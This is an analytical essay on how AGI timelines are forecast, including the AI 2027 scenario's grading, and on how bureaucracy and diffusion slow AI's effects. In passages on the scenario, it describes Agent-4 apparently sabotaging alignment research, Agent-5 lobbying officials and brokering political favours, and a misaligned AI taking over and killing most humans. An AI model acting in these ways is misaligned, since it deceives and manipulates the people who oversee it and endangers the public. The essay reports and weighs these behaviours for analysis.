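Forecasters check their probabilities with scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives 90% to each of ten events, another gives 60%, and six of the ten happen, their average scores are 0.33 and 0.24, so the more cautious forecaster wins. But if they had forecast only one event and it happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16, and the overconfident forecaster would have won. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so the date of its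 arrival will be weak evidence about who had the best probabilities.

### Models of the case and records of similar cases

A forecaster can reason from a model of the particular case, which psychologists call the inside view, or from the record of similar cases, which they call the outside view. Daniel Kahneman, who helped introduce the distinction, once worked with a team writing a school textbook. Based on their progress, they expected to finish in about two years, but they took eight. After they made this estimate, one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

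AGI has no obvious set of similar cases. One option is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in n trials, and we began with no idea how often it would, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m trials is:

m / (n + m + 1)

AI research has gone about 70 years without producing AGI. If each year counts as a trial, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. If each tenfold increase in training compute counts as a trial instead, there have been about 20 trials, and five more in the next decade would give a chance of 5/26, or 19%. Neither estimate accounts for what current models can do.

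The record of earlier AI forecasts is discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and of people whose predictions had already failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were asked. This record is a good reason to distrust a date that rests only on someone's expertise, but it is weaker evidence about a date that comes from a measured trend.

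Lifland uses both views. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people who work on AI safety were more likely than others to expect AGI soon. In April 2025 his model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not thought of. In August 2026 he still told readers of the AI Futures Project that 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected an AI even more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027. If he is right, the unadjusted model was closer. Allowing for unknown mistakes is sensible, but they can make the forecast date too late as well as too early.

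### Why the forecasters write stories

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that authors write most stories backwards, choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, whereas real events run forwards and don't happen in order to prove a point. He thought writing forwards, one year at a time, would complement more abstract arguments about AI.

His group, the AI Futures Project, now calls one use of the method "scenario scrutiny". In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group challenges anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether every company and government is acting in its own interests. If the writer can't produce such a story, the proposal probably has a gap.

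While drafting its later scenario, the group found a gap in its own plans. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either built a superhuman coder, but realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology, and this changed the policies it recommends in real life.

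They also apply scenario scrutiny to legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it would have little effect on that decision. The authors accept that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI might reject the story rather than the law. Scenario scrutiny therefore tests a proposal only against the assumptions of the story the writer chooses.

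Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors tried for a while to write a slowdown ending in which humanity had more than a few months to solve alignment, but could not make the politics realistic. This may be evidence that a long pause is unlikely, or it may show only that a small group with similar assumptions could not think of a way to get one.

The method has drawbacks, most of which the group admits. Phrases like "with 38% probability" are awkward in the middle of a story, so readers can't tell which events the authors are sure of. Readers also can't easily tell which details affect the ending. Authors can also become more confident merely by writing everything down, even if they have skipped over the parts that confuse them.

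### Ten steps at 80% each

A story is a conjunction, a claim that several things will all happen, so it can't be more likely than its least likely part. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader could therefore find every step convincing and still have good reason to think the story probably won't happen.

The steps in a story about AI are rarely independent. Suppose a story has ten steps, and there is a two-thirds chance that current methods can lead all the way to superintelligence. If they can, each step has a 95% chance of happening, and if they can't, each has a 50% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance overall. The chance of all ten happening would be about 11% if the steps were independent, but here it is 40%, because success at the early steps is evidence that the later ones will succeed too.

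Some steps also have substitutes. If China had not stolen OpenBrain's model, for example, it might have caught up through its own research. If half of all failed steps have a substitute that works, each step's effective chance rises from 80% to 90%.

| Assumption about the ten steps | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| Independent | 11% |
| All depend on whether current methods are enough | 40% |
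| Independent, but half of the failures have a substitute | 35% |

An outcome can also be more likely than any one story about it. If three independent routes each have an 11% chance of leading to an AI takeover, the chance that at least one does is about 30%. Refuting one detail of *AI 2027* therefore does little to refute its conclusion, unless the conclusion depends on that detail.

Yudkowsky calls careless multiplication of probabilities the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people estimate the chances of later stages from how things look today, when they should assume that the earlier stages have already happened. He says they also avoid probabilities close to 100% and forget other possible routes to the same result. In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at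 each gave him about a 2% chance overall, but he won. A candidate who had survived the first three stages was clearly stronger than he had looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should have been well above 50%.

Carlsmith multiplied stages more carefully in a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones were true. The product is about 5%. Raising the first five to 75%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60% increases it to about 18%. Few people could say with confidence which set of numbers was better, and Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

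Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust a very low probability that comes from a long list of stages, but it doesn't make a detailed story likely. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, the AIs kill almost everyone. Lifland told AXRP, however, that he thinks there is less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill all humans, since it could keep them alive using few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50%.

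Writers can't avoid the problem by choosing the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the more likely option will never include it, although there is an 84% chance that it happens at least once in five years. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few surprises. But any particular surprise would have been unlikely and easy for critics to attack.

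### Vividness, the year in the title and influence

People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, when they should find it less believable. In 1982, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its event was only one way the first group's event could happen.

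The AI Futures Project concedes that this can affect writers as well as readers. Someone who has described one future in detail can imagine it more easily than the futures they left out, and may come to think it more likely for that reason alone. The group tries to counter this partly by writing several scenarios that start from different conditions.

A year in a title is harder to balance in this way. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the authors kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland says that moving events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. He also thinks the title was one reason readers focused on the date more than the authors had expected.

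Forecasts can also influence what they predict. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. According to Sarma and colleagues, the semiconductor industry made this rate a shared target, and companies expected to lose business if they fell behind it. Similarly, a forecast that AGI is near could bring it nearer by attracting money and researchers, or delay it by persuading governments to slow AI down. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, so officials are at least hearing his forecasts.

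If his warnings succeed in slowing AI development, the dates he forecast will be wrong. Since August 2026, the group has therefore stated that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that it was allowing for political delays, but some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none. The new wording is clearer but makes the forecasts harder to test, because if a government slowed AI down, no one could find out whether they were right.

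### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The essay describes how each year from 2022 to 2026 might go. He foresaw training runs that cost over $100 million, export controls on AI chips, and better results from models that reason step by step.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores 35 of the story's predictions:

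| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect with longer-range forecasts. The evaluator found the results impressive and thought Kokotajlo had got the overall pace of progress right. One of his mistakes was to overestimate how effective AI propaganda would be.

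The scores depend on one person's judgement. The evaluator also changed several of them after showing a first version to Lifland, who by then worked with Kokotajlo and did not check every prediction. Selection is another problem, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers remember this story partly because its predictions turned out well. If 50 writers each had an independent 5% chance of doing as well by luck, there was a 92% chance that at least one would. *AI 2027* is a better test because people were already watching Kokotajlo when he wrote it.

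### How the authors graded AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what had happened by February 2026. They expressed each result as a pace. If a measure reaches a certain level 10 months into the story but takes 15 months in reality, its pace is 67%. Across all the quantitative predictions, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

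| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The headline figure depends on how the graders average the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions and then averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction separately would have given a higher figure, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For time horizons, they also had to decide which prediction to grade, because the graph they originally published contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the published curve predicted and 104% as fast as a corrected curve predicted.

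AI's speed-up of AI research, the measure that matters most to the plot, had one of the worst results, advancing at only 17% of the pace in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so by the end of the year it had only reached the level at which their story began.

By July 2026, new data suggested an overall pace of about 75%. The group's fuller assessment in August gave 70% to 90%, but by then the group had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, for SWE-bench Verified, was clearly wrong, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change in which predictions it counted.

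The August assessment also covered events. The authors had called early 2026 "Coding Automation", which fitted well, and the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones, close to the six months in the story. But the Chinese government did not appear to have merged its companies' AI projects in mid-2026, as it does in the story. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would be in a survey of the public. The authors wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure, because they think AI is much more prominent than a year earlier. They may well be right, but forecasters are more likely to question a measure when it shows their forecast was wrong.

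Publishing the grades is still valuable. The authors made predictions that could fail, admitted several failures and released the spreadsheet, so anyone who disagrees with their choices can redo the calculation. But they chose the original measures, and a score means little without a comparison. The best comparison is a survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. Participants expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Like *AI 2027*, they overestimated the SWE-bench score, and they did worse on revenue. However, they were not a fully separate group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, describes the survey as helping to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview".

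Kokotajlo uses the grades to forecast. At 75% of the story's pace, companies would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60% they would do so in early 2028. This method assumes the rest of the story is correct except for its pace. The predictions for 2025 and early 2026 mostly extended existing trends, so a scenario in which progress levelled off in 2027 could have received the same grades. The grades also provide no evidence yet about whether AIs will acquire lasting goals of their own.

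### Dates that moved out and back in

The AI Futures Project has published the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced in April 2026.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 |
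| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025 as progress was slower than in the story and Lifland corrected his model. They moved earlier in April 2026 because new models were completing longer tasks than expected and coding agents had become far more popular. For the full automation of coding, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier.

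The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expect one in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

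It is reasonable to revise a forecast. A forecaster who knows that the next evidence will probably bring the date closer should bring it closer now, so we should expect honest revisions to go in both directions, as these did. The size of the last surprise is more worrying, because an acceleration as large as the one METR's figures imply had less than a 4% chance under the group's most aggressive model.

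Suppose someone was 90% sure of a model that gave the acceleration a 4% chance, and assigned the remaining 10% to an unknown alternative that gave it a 40% chance. After seeing the acceleration, they should be only 47% sure of the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. One of their new forecasts uses the same model but keeps only the few simulated histories that match METR's estimate. These histories come from the least likely part of the model's original forecast, so they are a weak basis for a precise date.

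The group also used simpler methods that don't depend on the full model. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated gives late 2027, while extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The revision is therefore based on more than one calculation, but nearly all of it depends on recent evidence from one company.

The table also shows two forecasters' medians converging, from 31 years apart in 2021 to about four years apart in April 2026. Much of this was a response to the same evidence, since Lifland had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. But he says his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. The two forecasters' later agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

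### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with forecasters less closely connected to the scenario writers. Specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions) spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

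Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

These misses are a good reason to distrust superforecasters' long timelines for advanced AI. They are a weaker reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate for extinction, because someone who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right about how dangerous it is. The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate participants were on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term.

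The institute's later panel of AI experts disagreed just as widely about progress in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report the panel's 2025 forecasts of whether AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

Larger groups also now forecast earlier dates, though their answers depend heavily on the question. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in a 2022 survey of AI researchers and 2047 in a survey a year later. When the 2023 survey asked instead about automating all human labour, the median was 2116. Slow adoption may explain part of the 69-year gap, but its size suggests that many respondents did not have a settled probability that the survey could measure. On Metaculus, a website that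 combines many people's forecasts, the median for its own definition of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

### Missing validation and shared networks

Sarma and colleagues reviewed these methods for RAND in 2026. They mainly object that nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI against the event, and that few people have checked the models in other ways. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find errors in the code or build rival versions. Volunteers have done most of the outside checking that exists, such as titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model.

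They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which could lead them all to make the same mistake. This weakens their argument that the general movement towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models of compute. The people who answer surveys and bet in markets read about the compute models, and all of them react to the same new AI systems. Agreement between the methods is still evidence, but weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

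RAND's review also has some ties to the network. According to its acknowledgements, Kokotajlo and Cotra commented on it, as did Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of forecasts like theirs. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers checked and revised.

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as the most robust signals, and specific dates as among the least robust. They advise officials to prepare for several futures, including ones in which AGI arrives within a few years, and to decide in advance which developments would make them change their plans. One of their examples is AI that can finish multi-week software projects on its own, which officials can watch for without deciding whose probability to believe.

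## Bureaucracy and the delay between a capability and its use

An AI that can finish a multi-week software project changes nothing in a hospital or an army until somebody there uses it. Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology from its first working version into general use. One thing that slows it is bureaucratic friction, the delay and distortion caused by rules, procedures, divided authority and rival offices.

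A scenario writer has to allow for delays in four places:

1. Inside the laboratory, staff have to test a new model, secure it and connect it to their own tools before they can rely on it.
2. Inside government, officials need a budget, a contract, legal authority and the agreement of other offices.
3. Across the economy, workers have to learn new habits and companies have to reorganise.
4. Physical things take time to build. US power plants that opened in 2023 had typically waited nearly five years since applying to connect to the grid.

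These delays are largely separate, so a company could automate its research in a year when many hospitals were still sending faxes.

### One vote, three explanations

*Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison's book on the Cuban missile crisis, describes three ways to explain a government's decisions. One of them, the rational-actor model, treats the government as one person who compares the options and picks the best one for the country.

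In Graham Allison's organisational model, a government is a collection of organisations that follow routines, and its leaders can mostly choose only among things those organisations already know how to do. For example, a single actor who wanted to keep the Soviet missiles in Cuba secret would have hidden them, but Soviet crews laid out the sites just as they did at home and didn't camouflage them, so American analysts recognised them in photographs.

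In his bargaining model, a decision results from a contest between officials with different jobs, interests and influence, and may be one that none of them wanted at the start.

We can apply all three models to the October 2027 vote on Agent-4 in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario. The new Oversight Committee hears from safety researchers who want to stop using the model and from executives who say the evidence is inconclusive. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 would get more safety training and closer monitoring while work continued at almost full speed.

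A rational actor would weigh the risk of losing the race to China against the risk of an AI takeover. Suppose slowing down raises the chance of losing by 50 percentage points, and a takeover would be ten times as bad as losing. The government should then slow down if continuing adds more than 5 points to the chance of a takeover. After hearing that Agent-4 seems to be sabotaging alignment research, many people would put the figure higher. But a rational actor with the same evidence and aims always makes the same choice, so this model can't easily explain why the story has two endings.

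Under the organisational model, the government's response would depend on what it has already prepared. By August 2027 it is drawing up plans to take over rival companies' data centres and to attack Chinese ones, and it has agreed with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. A small group has also studied what to do about a rogue AI, but the intelligence agencies mainly feared that it would escape and ally with a foreign power. Agent-4 stays where it is and keeps producing excellent work, so it doesn't match the danger they planned for. Officials would probably order a review, and Agent-4 would keep running in the meantime because no one has to approve that. OpenBrain would probably retrain it and adjust its written principles, as AI companies usually do when a model misbehaves. The race ending describes almost exactly these fixes.

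The speed of events fits the organisational model less well. Within about a month, officials amend a contract, appoint the committee, hear both sides and vote. A real committee might spend that month on security clearances and legal advice. Agent-4 makes algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as usual, so a four-week procedural delay would allow nearly four years' worth of normal progress and have much the same effect as a vote to continue.

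The bargaining model explains the two endings most easily. Only two of the ten members need to switch sides to reverse the 6–4 vote, and a different appointment or worse press coverage that week might be enough. The model also explains the compromise, since the chief executive shaped what the others voted on. But under this model we would expect the losers to keep fighting. Congress has already issued subpoenas, and an insider has already leaked a memo. In the race ending, the safety researchers keep looking for evidence inside the company, but the four dissenting committee members play no further part.

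### Slow and fast military adoption

Carrying out a decision can take far longer than making it. In 2001 the US Air Force tried to start replacing its ageing refuelling planes by leasing a version of Boeing's 767 airliner. The lease collapsed in a corruption scandal that sent an Air Force official to prison. In February 2008 the Air Force chose a rival plane from Northrop Grumman and the European company EADS, but government auditors upheld Boeing's protest in June and the competition began again. Boeing won the new competition in February 2011 and delivered the first plane in January 2019, when its camera system was still defective. The 767 had been carrying passengers since 1982, so lack of technology explains little of the delay.

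Armed forces can adopt software faster. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video using machine learning, and American forces were using its first algorithms in the Middle East by December. A small team backed by senior officials had avoided much of the normal procurement system. Yet Maven became a permanent programme only in late 2023. An AI like Agent-5 could similarly reach a few commanders within months, while most of the armed forces waited years for it.

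### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known case for expecting slow diffusion appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity. They didn't predict that AI would stop improving, and they restated their argument in September after finding that many readers had misunderstood it. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, it has roughly four premises:

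1. A technology passes through four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people begin to use them, and organisations and laws adapt.
2. Each stage has its own speed limits, so faster progress at one stage doesn't remove the limits at the next.
3. Benefits and harms come from using AI, not from developing it.
4. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so the AI can't overcome them by improving its own design.

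*AI as Normal Technology* concludes that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities grow quickly, and that society will have many chances to shape them. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan illustrates the stages from capability to use with language models, an AI code editor, individuals who make simple apps with AI, and finally extreme personalisation.

The first two premises have plenty of historical support. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the slow parts depend on regulation or other outside constraints. In legal services, each side may use AI to produce more work for the other, with little benefit to society.

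The third premise fits *AI 2027* less well. Agent-4 does its damage inside the company that built it, before any customer can use it. This internal use bypasses the public stages where Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to react, so they need a separate argument for safety. Theirs is that people can keep control of an AI even if its goals are wrong, and that this doesn't look particularly hard. They acknowledge that someone could accept their economic argument and reject this one.

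Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing deployment with diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. A survey of American doctors found that 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

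The ChatGPT example also shows that some barriers to use can be removed quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to reason, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Most users had apparently not been selecting a reasoning model themselves. A software update can't remove other barriers, such as a hospital's need to change its staffing, insurance and legal responsibilities.

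Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's view of their thesis. This is consistent with a thesis about what happens after a capability exists, but it means only evidence about use can test it. For example, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss Google's claim that a team of AI agents built an entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt. Even if the claim is true, companies would still have to decide whether to trust that system with their data.

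A 2026 rebuttal, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is true, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more serious problem themselves when they admit that their whole thesis might fail, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

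### How electricity changed factories

The economic historian Paul David gave the classic example of slow diffusion in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990). In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners who adopted electricity used large motors at first to drive similar shafts and belts, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before.

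The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy roofs to support the shafts, or several storeys to keep them short. Managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved between them, and could repair one section without stopping the rest. Engineers had understood the potential of this method, called unit drive, by about 1900, but it spread only in the 1920s because scrapping steam-powered plants that still worked made no sense. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in growing industries, such as tobacco and transport equipment, where owners were building new plants anyway.

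Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* cites some of David's figures on factory electrification. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth then accelerated by about five percentage points in the 1920s, which David linked to the installation of electric motors.

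New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same percentage each year. If adoption rises from 5% to 50% in 20 years, that ratio goes from 1:19 to 1:1, growing by about 16% a year. At that rate, adoption takes another 20 years to reach 95%.

AI needs far less new equipment than electric motors did, because most offices already have computers and an internet connection. The example is still relevant to how people organise their work. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every meeting, approval and job description is doing something like group drive.

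### Ding's argument about national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite as an influence, applies similar reasoning to competition between countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the greatest advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, most widely through its economy. He disputes the idea that a country rises mainly by inventing new technologies and dominating the industries that make them. Spreading such a technology usually takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

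In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals and in much of science, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this to how widely the United States spread machine-based manufacturing, helped by practical engineering schools and common standards. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans feared it would overtake them. But American companies used computers more widely, and Japan never caught up.

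If Ding is right, DeepCent's two-month lag should matter much less than the committee believes, because it is tiny compared with the decades that each country will need to put AI to use. Kokotajlo and colleagues would reply that AI can supply the engineers whose scarcity slowed earlier technologies, and an AI that could do a skilled engineer's work would weaken that constraint. A country could also gain military power from a few narrow uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, without changing its whole economy. Ding's cases are therefore better evidence about long-term economic strength than about what a government could do with a superintelligence in its first year.

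### Adoption and measured effects in 2025 and 2026

According to the US Census Bureau, the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The odds of adoption grew by about 70% a year, compared with 16% for electric motors. If that rate continued, half of firms would be using AI by late 2029. The measured share also depends heavily on the question, and it jumped to roughly 17% when the bureau began asking about AI use in any part of the business.

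A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI very little, whereas David's figures measured electricity's share of all factory power. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026, found that about 70% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. More than 80% of the firms reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

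The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found something similar in Danish records covering about 25,000 workers in jobs where AI should be useful. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, but the chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

Other evidence suggests that larger effects have begun. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University published a study of the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, relative to less exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson later estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average rate over the previous decade. AI is only one possible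 cause of a single year's faster growth.

These findings are compatible, because AI is spreading very unevenly. According to Inference Magazine's review, software engineering is by far the most common professional use of Anthropic's models. The average effect across all firms can therefore stay close to zero while programmers' work changes completely. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, describes the same pattern in earlier technologies, whose effects on productivity were real but uneven and slow to appear in official statistics.

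In *AI 2027*, AI is by October 2027 doing a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Evidence from 2025 and early 2026 suggests that date is too early for the economy as a whole, though it might still prove right for programming.

### How AI 2027 deals with friction

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, addresses bureaucratic delay in several ways. In the race ending, Agent-5 lobbies the government to ease OpenBrain's path through the bureaucracy and brokers favours between politicians. In 2028 both America and China create special economic zones, where AI plans production and the usual rules don't apply. New medicines arrive every week but move through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow)" speed. In the slowdown ending, superintelligent AIs help the FDA with its work.

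The boldest claim is about how quickly robot production grows. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts buying car factories in February 2028. American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain expects to make a million a month by the middle of the year. In the race ending, the zones reach that rate by the end of 2028.

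The usual precedent for such a conversion is the Second World War. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, completed its first bomber there in autumn 1942 and reached a rate of one an hour in 1944. Some conversions went faster. Chrysler built its first tank about seven months after starting work on its factory, though it was not yet mass-producing them.

OpenBrain's conversion takes about five months, roughly a seventh of Willow Run's three years. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this would be faster than any conversion in history, but argue that superintelligent AIs could speak to every worker by phone, explain which part to install, and track every delivery. They also cite a remark by Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it with "a massive grain of salt".

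Better management would probably have helped at Willow Run, which struggled with design changes and untrained workers. Better management would help less with a shortage of parts. Robots need motors, gears and sensors, and the factories that make them would need more machines of their own before they could supply ten times as many. An AI could find spare stock and redesign the robot to use more common parts, but it would still have to wait for new machine tools. The conversion could be much faster than in wartime and still take a year or two.

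### Whether capable AI could remove its own obstacles

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become so capable that estimates of what it can't do will no longer apply. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers on AGI often treat it as a magical solvent that will dissolve human institutions.

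How much AI can shorten a delay depends on what causes it. Some delays come from a shortage of skilled people to do work such as writing applications, checking safety data or answering objections. Capable AI should shorten these a great deal. Others come from processes that take a set amount of time. Suppose a new drug spends seven years in human trials and ten months under review at the FDA. If AI made the review instant, the total time would fall by only 11%. Better drug design could reduce the number of failed trials, but doctors would still have to wait five years to see whether patients relapsed in that time.

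People who have a right to refuse can also cause delays. A court, a landowner or a Senate committee may understand the plan and still oppose it. AI can argue, bargain or find another route, but it has no authority to overrule them unless somebody grants it. In *AI 2027*, governments waive the rules inside the zones because of the arms race. This is reasonable, since governments have waived rules in wartime before, but the speed of the factories then depends on a political decision that other officials, companies and voters would contest.

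A determined company can sometimes get round an obstacle without superintelligence. When Musk's company xAI built its data centre in Memphis in 2024, it brought in portable gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The data centre was already running when local groups objected to the pollution and missing permits.

The AI Futures Project also denies that people are as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. In July 2025, an untested update led xAI's chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and produce hours of abuse. The company briefly withdrew Grok, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. About a week after the incident, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three other AI companies.

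This is good evidence that embarrassment won't stop adoption. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. A contract is also only a step towards use. In December 2025 the Pentagon offered a chatbot to about three million staff, but we can infer little from this about how many came to depend on it.

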